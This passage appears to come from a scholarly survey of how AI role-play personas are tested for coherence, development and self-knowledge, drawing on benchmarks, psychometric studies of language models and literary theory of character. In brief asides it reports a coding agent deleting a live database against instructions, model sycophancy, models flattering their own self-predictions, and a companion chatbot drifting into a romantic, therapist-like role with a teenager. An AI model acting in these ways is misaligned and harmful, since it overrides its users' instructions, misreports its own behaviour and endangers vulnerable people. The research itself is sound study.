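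Designers of role-play systems have to decide how much evidence should change a character. *EvolvingWorld* has a model keep a hidden record of unresolved tensions and emotional pressure, and update the character's profile only after a meaningful, lasting change. *PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets numerical thresholds. It updates a relationship after a single important event, but changes personality or speaking style only after evidence from at least 16 episodes, including six or more highly significant entries. It also waits between updates so that traits don't flip back and forth.

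These rules suit a long television series. Tang and colleagues' main example is Chandler Bing in *Friends*, who starts out afraid of commitment and becomes a trusting husband over several seasons. They call it a "stale-state failure" when a model captures his voice but still has him joke about commitment at his wedding. But the thresholds would rule out Iphigenia's change, because it happens within one play. They would also prevent a single near-mistake from changing Ines's personality, which may be right for a pharmacist but would exclude many good short stories.

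Tang and colleagues tested their system by having a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write characters' next lines in long dialogues from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*. The system scored 19.7% higher than other text-based methods on consistency with the character's profile. The judge compared each line with the profile it was given, so this score doesn't measure whether the profile had changed for a good reason. In a comparison on ten prompts, the full system scored only 0.20 points higher than a static profile that a language model had rewritten.

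### Characters at different points in a story

Novels are a convenient source of characters who ought to change, and researchers first used them to test whether a model knows what its character would know at a given point in the story. In *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024), for example, a model playing Harry Potter in his first year at school shouldn't know whom he will marry. The researchers produced 10,895 test items for 14 characters from four series of novels, and tested models on a sample of 600. The items covered future events, past events that the character had or hadn't witnessed, and general knowledge of the past.

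With ordinary prompting methods, no model correctly answered more than 51% of the questions about the character's future. GPT-4o scored 46% on these questions and 90% on those about events the character had witnessed. Its score on future events rose to 94.5% with an added step that first checked whether the event was in the character's future. These models are old, but the test design is still useful for checking a persona's memory.

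*TimeChara* can't measure development more broadly, because it treats personality as constant over time. The judge also seemed to favor characters who revealed things they shouldn't yet have known. A character who says "I don't know what you mean" shows less personality than one who talks happily about a future wife.

In *Living the Novel*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built characters from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*. Their system's memory labels each piece of information with its time in the story and blocks anything later than the moment the user has chosen. They asked the characters 100 questions about future events. The full system avoided spoilers in 90.8% of cases on average, while the systems without this memory scored between 26.8% and 42.2%. Unlike *TimeChara*, this test didn't include questions that the character should be able to answer, so a character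 who claimed to know nothing would have scored 100%.

Park, Park and Lim (2025), in *CharacterGPT*, tried to update the character as well as its knowledge. They had a model read a novel's summaries chapter by chapter and record eight aspects of a character, including motivations, relationships, and growth and change. This produced 16 successive versions of Megumin, a mage in a Japanese fantasy series, and users can talk to any of them.

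Park and colleagues gave four characters a 120-question personality test and compared the results with ratings by one of the authors, who had read the novels several times. For Megumin, the total gap fell from 621 points with GPT-4 and an ordinary document to 339 with their method. But each character had only one set of human ratings, so these figures don't measure whether the character changed correctly. The evidence for change over time is a set of examples. When asked at three points about her greatest recent difficulty, Megumin described three different events. This shows that her memories had changed, but not necessarily her personality.

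*ArcANE* tests behaviour more directly by asking a character the same question at different stages of a story. In one scenario, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate later, and accept later still. The benchmark has 4,854 such scenarios, based on 570 changes in the values, motives or relationships of 87 characters from 19 novels. A judge compares the model's answer at each stage with a reference answer.

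All six models did best when given a description of the character's development up to that point. Their overall scores, out of 100, were 2.2 to 8.4 points higher than with the best alternative, such as chapter summaries or passages from the novel. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the advantage was only 0.5 points on scenes from the novel but 7.7 points on situations outside its world. Retrieving a passage helps when the novel contains the answer, but in a new situation the model needs some idea of who the character has become.

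A control replaced this description with one of another character from the same novel, in the same format. The two models that had gained most from the correct description in this part of the study did no better with the wrong one than with none. This supports the idea behind the second condition, since the models needed information about how this particular character had changed. However, the same automated process produced both the descriptions and the reference answers, so part of the gain may come from their sharing one reading of the character.

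The benchmark also shows why a developer can't just train a model to give the right answer at each stage. Further training on stage-by-stage scores raised those scores by about nine points according to each of three judges. But for the sequence of answers as a whole, one judge's score rose by 5.7 points while the other two judges' scores fell by 5.0 and 5.8.

### Fixed traits and changing moods

In these novels an author has already decided how the character should change, but nobody has written the rest of Ines's life. In *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a case closer to hers, in which events affect invented characters over time. They divide a persona into fixed traits, medium-term stress and sense of purpose, and short-term mood. Mood can move by one or two points out of ten in a single turn, while stress and purpose usually move by less than half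 a point.

GPT-4o estimates how much each event should affect a character based on the character's traits, so the same event can affect two people differently. Lisa, one of the characters, is anxious and introverted. When her film wins an award, a model without this system might have her look forward to networking all night. With it, she is happy but worries about what she could have done better, and plans a quiet dinner with close friends.

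A judge scores how well each reply fits the character's traits ($L$), mood ($S$), and purpose and stress ($M$):

$$\text{score} = \min\left(L,\ \frac{S + M}{2}\right)$$

Taking the minimum prevents a convincing mood from making up for a broken trait. Qi and colleagues tested five characters with three models, mostly on early successes followed by setbacks. The average score rose from 0.73 with a fixed description to 0.92 with the full system. Most of the gain came from the mood score, which rose from 0.57 to 0.98, while the score for purpose and stress fell slightly.

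The comparison favours the new system, because the baseline had no memory of its earlier replies and its mood stayed neutral throughout. The full system could also rewrite replies that the scoring method had rated poorly. Without these rewrites, tracking the character's state still scored 0.89, so the rewriting explains only a small part of the gain.

Trait scoring raises another problem. A reply gets 1 for a trait it clearly shows, 0.25 if the trait doesn't come up, and 0 if it contradicts the trait. The full system got a perfect trait score in every configuration, so by these rules nearly every reply displayed every trait. Real people and most round characters don't show all their traits every time they speak.

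Qi and colleagues keep traits fixed, which also limits what can count as development. Ines could become tired or discouraged over the night, but she could never become a more patient person. Tang and colleagues allow personality to change slowly, which is closer to what happens in novels. For a real pharmacy's chatbot, fixed traits may be preferable.

### The Narrative Continuity Test

Natangelo's framework, published in October 2025, asks whether a chatbot remains the same conversational partner over time. It has five requirements, which he calls axes:

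- **Situated memory:** The system remembers important facts, knows when it learned them and uses them when they matter. If a user mentions a food allergy in the first session, it should affect a meal plan in the fifth.
- **Goal persistence:** The system keeps its aims until it achieves or openly revises them, and puts accuracy and safety before pleasing the user.
- **Autonomous self-correction:** The system notices its own mistakes, and its corrections continue to affect what it does.
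- **Stylistic and semantic stability:** The system keeps a recognisable manner and stable positions on facts and values, and explains any revision.
- **Persona and role continuity:** The system keeps its declared identity and respects the limits of its role. A chatbot that says it doesn't diagnose illnesses shouldn't later prescribe an antibiotic.

Natangelo considers all five necessary and none sufficient. Despite its name, this is a conceptual framework, with no standard questions, scoring procedure or pass mark. His cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change it, show that these failures happen but not how often.

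The framework allows change as long as the context motivates it and the system openly signals it. The first requirement resembles the second condition for development, though a reason in the context isn't always a reason for the particular character. The second requirement suits facts and commitments, since a user needs to know if a chatbot changes its answer about a drug interaction. It suits manner less well. Characters in fiction often change before they notice it, and Ines would sound strange if she told a customer that she had decided to become more patient.

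### Whether an assistant should develop

A good assistant changes in response to a conversation by accepting corrections, remembering what the user has told it and revising its plans when they fail. Qi and colleagues object to characters who answer sustained provocation with the same polite phrases, and many users would find this irritating in an assistant too. Some personas need to develop more fully. For example, a trainee therapist could learn more from a simulated patient who improves slowly than from one who can't improve.

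The case against character development starts from the same concern for predictability and safety as the case for constant values. The user also controls much of what happens over months of conversation. For example, a lonely user might confide in an assistant every night, which in a novel would be an excellent reason for the assistant to grow attached.

Natangelo discusses a lawsuit brought by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself. She partly blames the months he spent talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. Messages quoted in press reports and court documents seem to show it turning from a playful companion into a romantic partner and something like a therapist. Such a change could meet all three conditions for development and still be dangerous, because the conditions test only whether a change makes sense for the character.

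It therefore seems best to let a general-purpose assistant change what it knows and how it approaches a task, and to a lesser extent its manner, while its values and the limits of its role stay fixed. A character in a story can reasonably have more freedom, as long as the model playing it keeps to its own safety rules. Ines, as a pharmacy's chatbot, might learn during a conversation that a customer needs things explained slowly, but her advice on the maximum dose should not depend on how long they have talked or how well they get on.

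## What a persona says, does and leaves unsaid

Before anyone can judge whether a persona has changed, they have to find out what it is like. Readers of fiction have the same task, and *Character* lists three sources of information they can use:

- **Explicit statement:** The text names a property. Ines says, "I've no patience for small talk."
- **Inference from cues:** Readers work out a property from details such as behaviour. Ines hands a man his tablets while he is still describing his holiday.
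- **General knowledge and convention:** Readers supply what the text leaves out. Nobody says that Ines is tired, but she works nights. Convention can add more, as when readers take a storm outside as a sign of a character's mood.

In a novel, an explicit statement about a character may be false if it comes from an unreliable narrator or another character. A persona usually has no narrator, and its system prompt works more like a stage direction. When a novelist writes that a woman is gentle, that usually makes her so, but a model playing Ines can be told that she is gentle with frightened customers and still be brusque with them.

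Each source suggests a test. A researcher can ask the persona about itself, compare its answers with its behaviour, and ask it about things its description leaves open.

### Asking with a questionnaire

Psychologists often measure personality by asking people to rate statements about themselves. The Big Five Inventory has 44 of these, such as "Is talkative" and "Worries a lot", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A person's scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism are their average ratings of the statements about each trait. Some statements count in reverse, so agreeing with "Is reserved" lowers the score for extraversion.

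A language model's answers to the same questions depend partly on the order and wording of the questions. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave 23 open models this inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on darker traits such as narcissism. They put the questions in 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each one. In these tests the models always chose their most probable answer, so the variation came from the order or wording rather than from random sampling.

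Larger models were steadier, but even above 400 billion parameters the standard deviation exceeded 0.3 points, which Tosato and colleagues consider substantial. A model that answers one question ten times, with nine 4s and one 3, has a standard deviation of 0.3. That variation is noticeable but hardly a change of character. In the four largest models, paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering.

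Two apparent ways to reduce the variation in models' answers didn't work reliably. Letting models reason before answering generally made their answers more variable, perhaps because they found different justifications each time. Rewriting the statements to suit a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", didn't significantly change the variation.

Studies suggest that a model's average over many answers is much steadier than its single answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questions twice with identical prompts, and only 70.5% of the pairs of answers matched. But averaging each model's answers to 35 repeated questions produced two sets of averages that correlated at 0.915. *PTCBENCH* (2026) also reports very little variation in trait scores over five neutral trials. A researcher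 should therefore put little weight on a single answer from Ines about whether she is patient, and more on her average over a dozen related questions.

Interviews are an alternative to rating scales. *InCharacter* (2024), an early benchmark for role-play, turned questionnaire items into open-ended questions and had a language model infer the character's traits from the answers. In an interview, Ines can explain that she is patient with some people and not with others. But the interview still records her account of her behaviour, and she may not behave as she says.

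### Comparing the answers with behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether questionnaire scores predict what models do. Twelve chat models filled in questionnaires and then did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to give way to a user's opinion). In the risk task, a model was told that some of 32 cards would lose it points and chose how many to turn over.

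Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The design may be partly responsible, because much of the analysis compared repeated runs of the same model. If a model never varied between runs, this comparison could not find a correlation, even if the model described itself accurately.

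The researchers' second experiment avoids this difficulty by changing the persona. When they told models to be agreeable, the models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. However, the sycophancy task used moral dilemmas, and an agreeable person might still stand firm on a moral question, so the result could partly reflect a poor choice of behaviour to test.

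Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, dealt with this objection by trying out their scenarios on people first. They kept 11 scenarios in which people's decisions correlated with their questionnaire answers, at between 0.21 and 0.54. The gap between a model's answers and its decisions is then

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2$$

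Here $K_i$ is the questionnaire score for trait $i$, $D_i$ is the score from decisions, and $M$ is the number of runs. People had a gap of 0.445, or a typical difference of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Among the larger Qwen3 models, the gap rose with size from 0.234 to 1.541, and the latter is a typical difference of about 1.2 points. Like the one-sentence bot, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did well on the measure by showing almost no personality. Its gap was only 0.189, mainly because all its scores were near the middle of the scale.

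Human personality tests might cover the wrong topics for models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about habits that models have, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, but their correlation with human ratings of the models' behavior averaged only 0.09. The ratings were noisy, but consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more.

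Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, although with 25 models even this could be chance. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with automatic judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's ratings. Anyone who checked the questionnaire only against automatic judges would have thought it worked quite well.

A model's self-reports can also stay stable while its behavior drifts. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing strongly marked personas gave almost the same questionnaire answers about themselves at turn 18 as at turn 6, with an average change of +0.20. But observers' ratings of how strongly the persona showed fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format.

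### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. More specific questions predict actions better. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about particular intentions, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in the coming game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions and related attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average in the tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to the corresponding figure for people.

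When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between them overall. For sycophancy, the average correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The questions had introduced a policy for the model to evaluate, and models tended to adopt whatever policy they had just read about. Giving the models personas mostly made their self-reports steadier, but it didn't restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

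This is another reason to question Ines in a separate copy of the conversation. If she says at the counter that she never rushes anyone, the statement may make her slow down with the next customer.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked for something closer to an if-then profile. They asked each model how often it would give up a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects, rather than how sycophantic it was in general, and compared its predictions with its behaviour. They did the same for eight other tests of behaviour. When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject.

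Seeing the exact test questions raised the average correlation to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.28, when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, so the models showed no special knowledge of themselves. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. Given the same record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model also predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did. In fiction, a narrator or an attentive reader often understands a character better than the character does, so this result alone doesn't make a persona different from a fictional character.

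Training on such records helped a little with the behaviour concerned, but it also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

Self-reports are also only a rough guide to ordinary habits. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks and labelled their working habits on 23 scales, such as when a model asks the user questions. The models' own descriptions matched their most common behaviour on roughly half of the scales.

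One experiment suggests why a model's self-reports can differ from its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of four small open models. They built some adjustments from descriptions of risk-loving people and others from the model's own bold and cautious choices. The adjustments built from descriptions clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but never changed behaviour. Those built from choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on self-reports.

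The changes in behaviour hardly carried over from one gambling task to another, so "boldness" may be too broad a term for what the researchers adjusted. They could usually make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, by combining the two kinds of adjustment in opposite directions. These models had seven or eight billion parameters, and much larger ones may work differently.

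### When a mismatch belongs to the character

A character who talks cautiously but gambles recklessly may be badly written, or he may be a hypocrite. Jane Austen's Emma Woodhouse is sure that she understands other people's feelings, yet she is certain that Mr Elton loves her friend Harriet until he proposes to Emma herself. Emma would score high for insight on a questionnaire and low if judged by her behaviour, and removing that difference would ruin the novel.

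Maud is another invented pharmacist. Her description says that she thinks of herself as endlessly patient but cuts people off. The table compares her with Ines, who knows that she is impatient. The invented scores run from 1 (no patience) to 5 (endless patience), and the last column adds up how far the two scores are from what the description calls for.

| Persona | What she says | What she does | Gap | Distance from description |
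|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, as described | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ines, chatting with everyone | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Maud, as described | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Maud, admitting her impatience | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Maud has the largest gap when the model plays her perfectly. Before each decision, Yang and colleagues' remedy for gaps makes the model list its traits, consider which ones matter in the situation, and plan how to act consistently with them. This reduced the gap in 12 of 13 models, but it would probably make the model play Maud less accurately, because self-deceiving people don't normally list their faults before making a decision.

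Without a description to check against, a pattern can help distinguish self-deception from error. Maud should overrate her patience every time and be more accurate about things she takes no pride in, such as her typing speed. The direction of the error isn't enough by itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. Many models share this bias, so it is weak evidence about any particular persona, though in a novel it would look like vanity. Not all errors flatter the model. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), the largest average gap between claims and behaviour was for impulsiveness under strong emotion, and models often claimed more of it than they showed.

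The default Assistant has no dramatic reason to deceive itself, and users and developers may rely on what it says about its own behaviour. For the Assistant, a mismatch between what it says it does and what it does is therefore a flaw.

### Lady Macbeth's children

In Shakespeare's *Macbeth*, Lady Macbeth says she has nursed a baby, but no child of hers appears and Shakespeare never specifies how many she had. The critic L. C. Knights used the question "How many children had Lady Macbeth?" as the title of a 1933 essay to ridicule critics who wrote about characters as if they were real people. The question has no answer because nothing beyond the play can settle it.

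Philosophers call this the incompleteness of fictional characters. A biography of a real pharmacist may omit where she trained, but she still trained somewhere. Because Ines's description omits it, there is no fact about where she trained.

Readers fill many such gaps without noticing. Marie-Laure Ryan explained this in 1980 with the principle of minimal departure, which holds that readers assume a storyworld is like the real world unless the text indicates otherwise. They take it for granted that Ines has lungs, had parents and needs sleep.

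Kendall Walton objected that the principle would allow infinitely many inferences. If everything true of the real world carried over, the story of Ines would include the exact height of every mountain in Peru. He thought that simple conventions about what follows from what would be enough, without appealing to readers' beliefs about the world. *Character* replies that this multiplies conventions and can't explain how readers find the right one without appealing to what they know about the world. It suggests limiting the inferences by relevance. Readers fill in what matters to the communication, so they assume that Ines has a pharmacist's training but don't consider the heights of mountains in Peru.

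A user in a chat can make anything relevant by asking about it, whereas no reader can ask Lady Macbeth how many children she had. If a customer asks Ines the same question, the model will probably give a number.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds compared this to a game of twenty questions in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model can answer without having settled on an object, as long as each answer fits the earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits.

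On this view, a persona is a range of possible characters, and each answer narrows the range. Ines has no home town until she names one, and after that she should keep to it. A model that reasons privately before it replies could choose an object at the start, but only if it writes its choice down and can still see it later.

### The Assistant's own gaps

The default Assistant has gaps too. In the 2025 essay *The Void*, as Ko and Geiping summarise it, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the Assistant began as a fictional character that nobody had fully described, and that patterns from pre-training and post-training filled in the rest. For the earliest version, fourteen sample conversations can establish that the Assistant is helpful and polite, but they leave open what it enjoys, what it would do under pressure and whether it has any subjective experience.

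Much of the material available for filling those gaps is human writing about AI, including science fiction. Blandfort and Pawar's results fit this account, since the models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. The results don't prove it, because a model could have a well-defined character and be bad at describing it.

The argument is also weaker for an assistant whose developer has written a long account of its character, as Anthropic has for Claude. More description leaves fewer gaps, but the parts have to fit together, and adding unrelated facts doesn't necessarily make a character easier to understand.

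Some gaps in a persona's history should stay unfilled. If a customer asks Ines what she did yesterday, she can invent a trip to the market and still be a good character. If a user asks the Assistant the same question, an invented trip would be a false statement about a real system, so it is better for the Assistant to say that it has no yesterday in the way a person does.

### A gap test

The following test is new, and its figures are invented. In ten fresh conversations, a researcher asks Ines about something missing from her description. The researcher then groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates their entropy using the cross-task metric's formula with base-2 logarithms. The entropy is 0 bits if all ten answers agree, 1 bit if they split five and five, and about 3.3 bits if they all differ. A refusal counts as an answer, so a private character who always declines to discuss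 her family gets 0 bits.

To check whether an answer comes from a stereotype, which the entropy alone can't show, the researcher changes one detail that shouldn't matter much, such as the persona's name, and repeats the test. The effect of the name is the entropy of all twenty answers together minus the average of the entropies calculated separately for each name.

| Question | Answers as Ines | Entropy as Ines | Answers as Ingrid | Effect of the name |
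|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did you grow up? | Portugal 10 | 0 bits | Sweden 10 | 1 bit |
| Any brothers or sisters? | one brother 5, none 5 | 1 bit | one brother 5, none 5 | 0 bits |
| Do you like cooking? | yes 9, no 1 | 0.47 bits | yes 5, no 5 | 0.15 bits |

Ines's answers about her brother vary between conversations. This is usually harmless because each customer hears one version, much as two productions of *Macbeth* can imagine different pasts for Lady Macbeth. The variation matters if the same customer comes back, or if he asks about something he relies on, such as whether the pharmacy is open on Sundays.

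This entropy can't detect a contradiction within one conversation. To test for that, the researcher has to rephrase the question after twenty exchanges and count how often the answer changes. If Ines says at midnight that she has a brother and by two says she is an only child, the customer has a reason to doubt her, even if her first answer was the same in all ten conversations. Line-to-line consistency would also catch this if the subject came up twice.

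Ines's answers about where she grew up have the best possible entropy, but they depend entirely on her name. Many women called Ines are Portuguese, so the inference is a fair use of minimal departure, though giving the same answer ten times out of ten shows more certainty than the name justifies. It would be worse if her name also determined how religious she was or how well she did arithmetic.

*Character* cites Richard Dyer's distinction between social types and stereotypes. Social types come from a society the reader knows and can appear in almost any plot, while stereotypes are ready-made images of the unknown that come with a story. A tired night-shift worker is a social type. If Ines always turns out to have left a poor village to support her mother, the model has probably supplied a stereotype along with its plot.

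The answers about cooking show why ten conversations are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the name had no effect, a difference at least as large as nine against five would occur about one time in seven. Low entropy across ten conversations is also weak evidence that a fact is fixed. If Ines gives a different answer in a tenth of all conversations, that answer will not appear in a set of ten 35% of the time, or in a set of thirty 4% of the time. Sampling settings can also lower entropy, since a model that always picks its most probable words will give nearly the same answer every time.

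Answers that agree across conversations can also be wrong. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients from published cases and filled in a symptom questionnaire. In 30% of the combinations of question and test condition, the score was identical in all 50 runs. Yet the simulated patients' overall scores were higher than the published ones. The models apparently produced the same exaggerated version of such a patient each time. There is no real person to compare Ines with, so the researcher can only check whether her answers fit her description and whether they change with details that shouldn't matter.

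Models also fill in missing details about the user. Song and colleagues found that Qwen and Google models often did this without asking or stating their assumptions, while most of the larger GPT and Claude models stated them. In their example, a travel plan assumes access to a car, and a user who depends on buses might discover this only after booking a place to stay. Unstated assumptions about the user matter more than anything in Ines's biography. If a man asks how many painkillers to take for a headache and Ines doesn't ask who they are for, she may give him an adult dose for his six-year-old.

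## Readers and automatic judges of coherence

Readers supply part of any character, so a coherence rating depends on the reader as well as the persona. How much this matters depends on what a character is, which critics debated for much of the twentieth century.

One side treated characters as imagined people. Freud, for instance, thought he could describe what had remained unconscious in Hamlet's mind. The other side insisted that a character consists of words. Knights's joke about Lady Macbeth's children belongs to this tradition, and so does *S/Z* (1970), in which the French critic Roland Barthes described a character as a web of small units of meaning attached to a proper name. According to *Character*, these units correspond to traditional character traits when examined closely.

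Hochman took the first side. Weststeijn (2004) reports in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Character* that Hochman believed we look at literary figures in fundamentally the same way as we look at people in real life. Weststeijn also repeats the narrative theorist Seymour Chatman's point that readers can remember a character vividly after forgetting the words that created it. This is a good reason to think that a character is more than its wording, but it doesn't show that a character resembles a person, because people also remember the rules of a game without remembering how anyone phrased them.

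The two positions suggest different measures. If Ines is a bundle of traits attached to a name, her coherence is a property of the transcript, and software could in principle calculate it. If she is an imagined person, somebody has to try to understand her in order to judge whether she is coherent.

### Characters as mental models

Later theories focus more on the reader's mind. In 2001, Ralf Schneider described a character as a mental model that a reader builds from the text and keeps revising. Eder agrees that audiences form such models but doesn't think a character is identical to any of them. Viewers of *Casablanca* argue about whether Rick and Ilsa really love each other, and assume that some answers are better than others. Nobody would take seriously a viewer who thought Rick was an alien. Eder therefore considers characters to be shared constructs that depend on rules of communication.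 On this view, readers' ratings are evidence of whether Ines is coherent, but a reader can be wrong about her.

Schneider's theory combines two processes. In top-down processing, a reader applies a category and fits new information into it. Someone who learns that Ines is a pharmacist may expect her to be careful and rather formal, and may read her dry replies that way. In bottom-up processing, the reader collects details that don't fit any existing category and builds an individual from them. Ines's question about the dog may start this process. Later information can also overturn an impression of a character that seemed settled.

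Ingham (2020), in a thesis on characters in Terry Pratchett and Margaret Atwood, objects that Schneider's model lacks detail about how the text drives the process. This limits the model's use for measurement, because it explains why two raters might see different people in one transcript but doesn't predict which sentence will make them abandon a category.

Bortolussi and Dixon developed a more experimental approach called psychonarratology. They distinguish the features of a text, which anyone can identify, from what readers construct from those features. Dixon and Bortolussi (2001) assume that readers represent a narrator much as they would represent the other person in a conversation. Chatbot users are in an actual conversation, so they should be at least as likely to do this.

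They explain how readers infer traits in the same way that psychologists explain how we judge people. If somebody is friendly every time we meet, we conclude that she is a friendly person. If we have met her only once, we compare her behaviour with what people usually do in that situation. Bell (2026), in *Social Chatbots and Character*, cites their experimental evidence that a character's actions contribute to the traits readers report. When a character acts against an established trait, readers' responses are likely to depend on how deep the change is and on what they believe about how people change. A rater who thinks night work makes everybody erratic may forgive Ines for behaviour that another rater would mark as incoherent.

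### What users of character.ai complain about

In her own study, Bell looks at people who choose to talk to characters. On character.ai, users create chatbots by giving them a name, a greeting and a description, and can also talk to characters that others have made. The platform had more than 20 million monthly active users when she collected her data.

From June to August 2024, Bell observed the platform's Reddit community, which had over 2.6 million members. She did so covertly so that her presence wouldn't affect what people wrote. She concentrated on posts that Reddit ranked as "Hot", identified recurring themes and closely analysed the wording of selected posts. She also talked to several chatbots to give examples of how they write.

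Inconsistent characters were one of the main themes. In a post with 193 votes and 41 comments, a user complained that supposedly evil characters grow a conscience as soon as someone mentions being sad, and that calm, cold ones turn violent over a harmless joke. The evil characters may have been drifting towards the default Assistant's kindness, but that can't explain the violent ones. A villain who softens at the sight of grief could be a convincing surprise in a novel, but this user evidently found nothing in the characters to explain the change, and asked who reacts like that in real life.

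Bell analyses such complaints with three components of character that the narrative theorist James Phelan proposed:

- **Mimetic:** the character as the image of a possible person. The user's question about real life belongs here.
- **Thematic:** the character as the representative of an idea or a group. Bell puts the complaint that characters don't stay true to their supposed personalities here.
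- **Synthetic:** the character as something artificial that somebody has constructed. Complaints about filler replies belong here.

The components overlap, since a badly constructed character will also be hard to believe in, but a questionnaire with a separate question for each of the three would show what a rater's score means. A rater who gives Ines 6 out of 10 for coherence might mean that no real pharmacist would talk like that, that she is no longer the dry and precise character in her description, or that her replies are clumsily written.

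Bell adds two kinds of mimetic response. In a **transmimetic response**, users compare a chatbot with the same character elsewhere, such as in a film or a book. One Reddit user wrote that a chatbot playing such a character described itself wrongly. Ines has no earlier version, so users can't respond to her this way, but the response would matter for any persona based on a known character.

Users have a **hypermimetic response** when they suspect that a human is writing the replies. One user became convinced of this when a character interrupted a role-play with "wait what". Another found the chatbots so convincing that they sent the same messages to one character from several phones, and concluded that it wasn't a real person. The site displayed a reminder that everything characters say is made up, but this evidently didn't convince every user.

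In both kinds of complaint, the chatbot has often stepped out of character. Some users see this as poor quality and others as a sign that somebody real is there. A rating of how human a persona seems could therefore go up because the persona has become incoherent.

Bell's study is qualitative, so it can't show how common these responses are. People chose to post, probably often because something had annoyed or frightened them, and satisfied users had less reason to write. Bell also couldn't see the conversations users described. An evil character may have softened for no reason, or the user may have left out the messages that led up to it. The chatbots she tried herself were mostly consistent, so they don't show what the complaints were about.

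### The character and its performer

A user who complains about a chatbot may be judging the character or whatever is playing it. Bell discusses three scholars who have written about this double view:

- Blom, in *Voice assistants as characters—or not* (2022), writes about assistants such as Siri and Alexa. She argues that users treat them as having human intentions while tacitly understanding that they are AI, which she calls "double-consciousness".
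- Wilde (2025) separates two effects. The Eliza effect, named after a simple chatbot from the 1960s, is an emotional involvement with technology that people usually reserve for one another. The character effect is the construction of a character within a game of make-believe. He suggests that users of character.ai distinguish the language model from the role it is playing.
- Bernini, in *AI as character* (2025), writes that users know they are the only human in the conversation but partly forget it. He also asks where users feel the character is. They can feel drawn into its fictional world, and they can feel that parts of the fiction have entered their own.

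Bell's evidence only partly fits Wilde's suggestion. Users did distinguish the character from "the bot" that played it badly. But in the posts Bell analyses most closely, they blamed the bot as if it were an actor with a will, and didn't mention the language model. Bell sees this as a mistake about where the text comes from. The users may just have been speaking loosely, since people also say that a printer refuses to work without believing it has a will.

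Ratings should assess the character's coherence separately from the quality of the model's performance, because either can be high when the other is low.

### The principle of charity

Readers usually try to make sense of a character before they give up on it, which the media scholar Jan-Noël Thon calls the principle of charity. As Bell explains it, audiences look for every other explanation before accepting that a character is paradoxical. If nothing in the story helps, they may consider what the author probably intended or the conventions of the medium.

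Bell, for example, interprets one of her own conversations with a chatbot based on Pip from the cartoon *South Park*, who is based on the hero of Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The chatbot called Estella a sweet girl who was always looking out for everyone, although she is nothing like that in either work. Bell suggests that this makes Pip seem as naive as he is in the cartoon. Her reading is attractive, but the model may simply have got Estella wrong.

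Good readers interpret characters charitably, and without that charity every round character would seem inconsistent. It becomes a problem when researchers treat a reader's rating as a measurement of the model. If Ines is brisk at midnight and chatty at 2 a.m., a rater may decide that she gets lonely as the night goes on, and then give the transcript a high coherence score because of an explanation the rater supplied.

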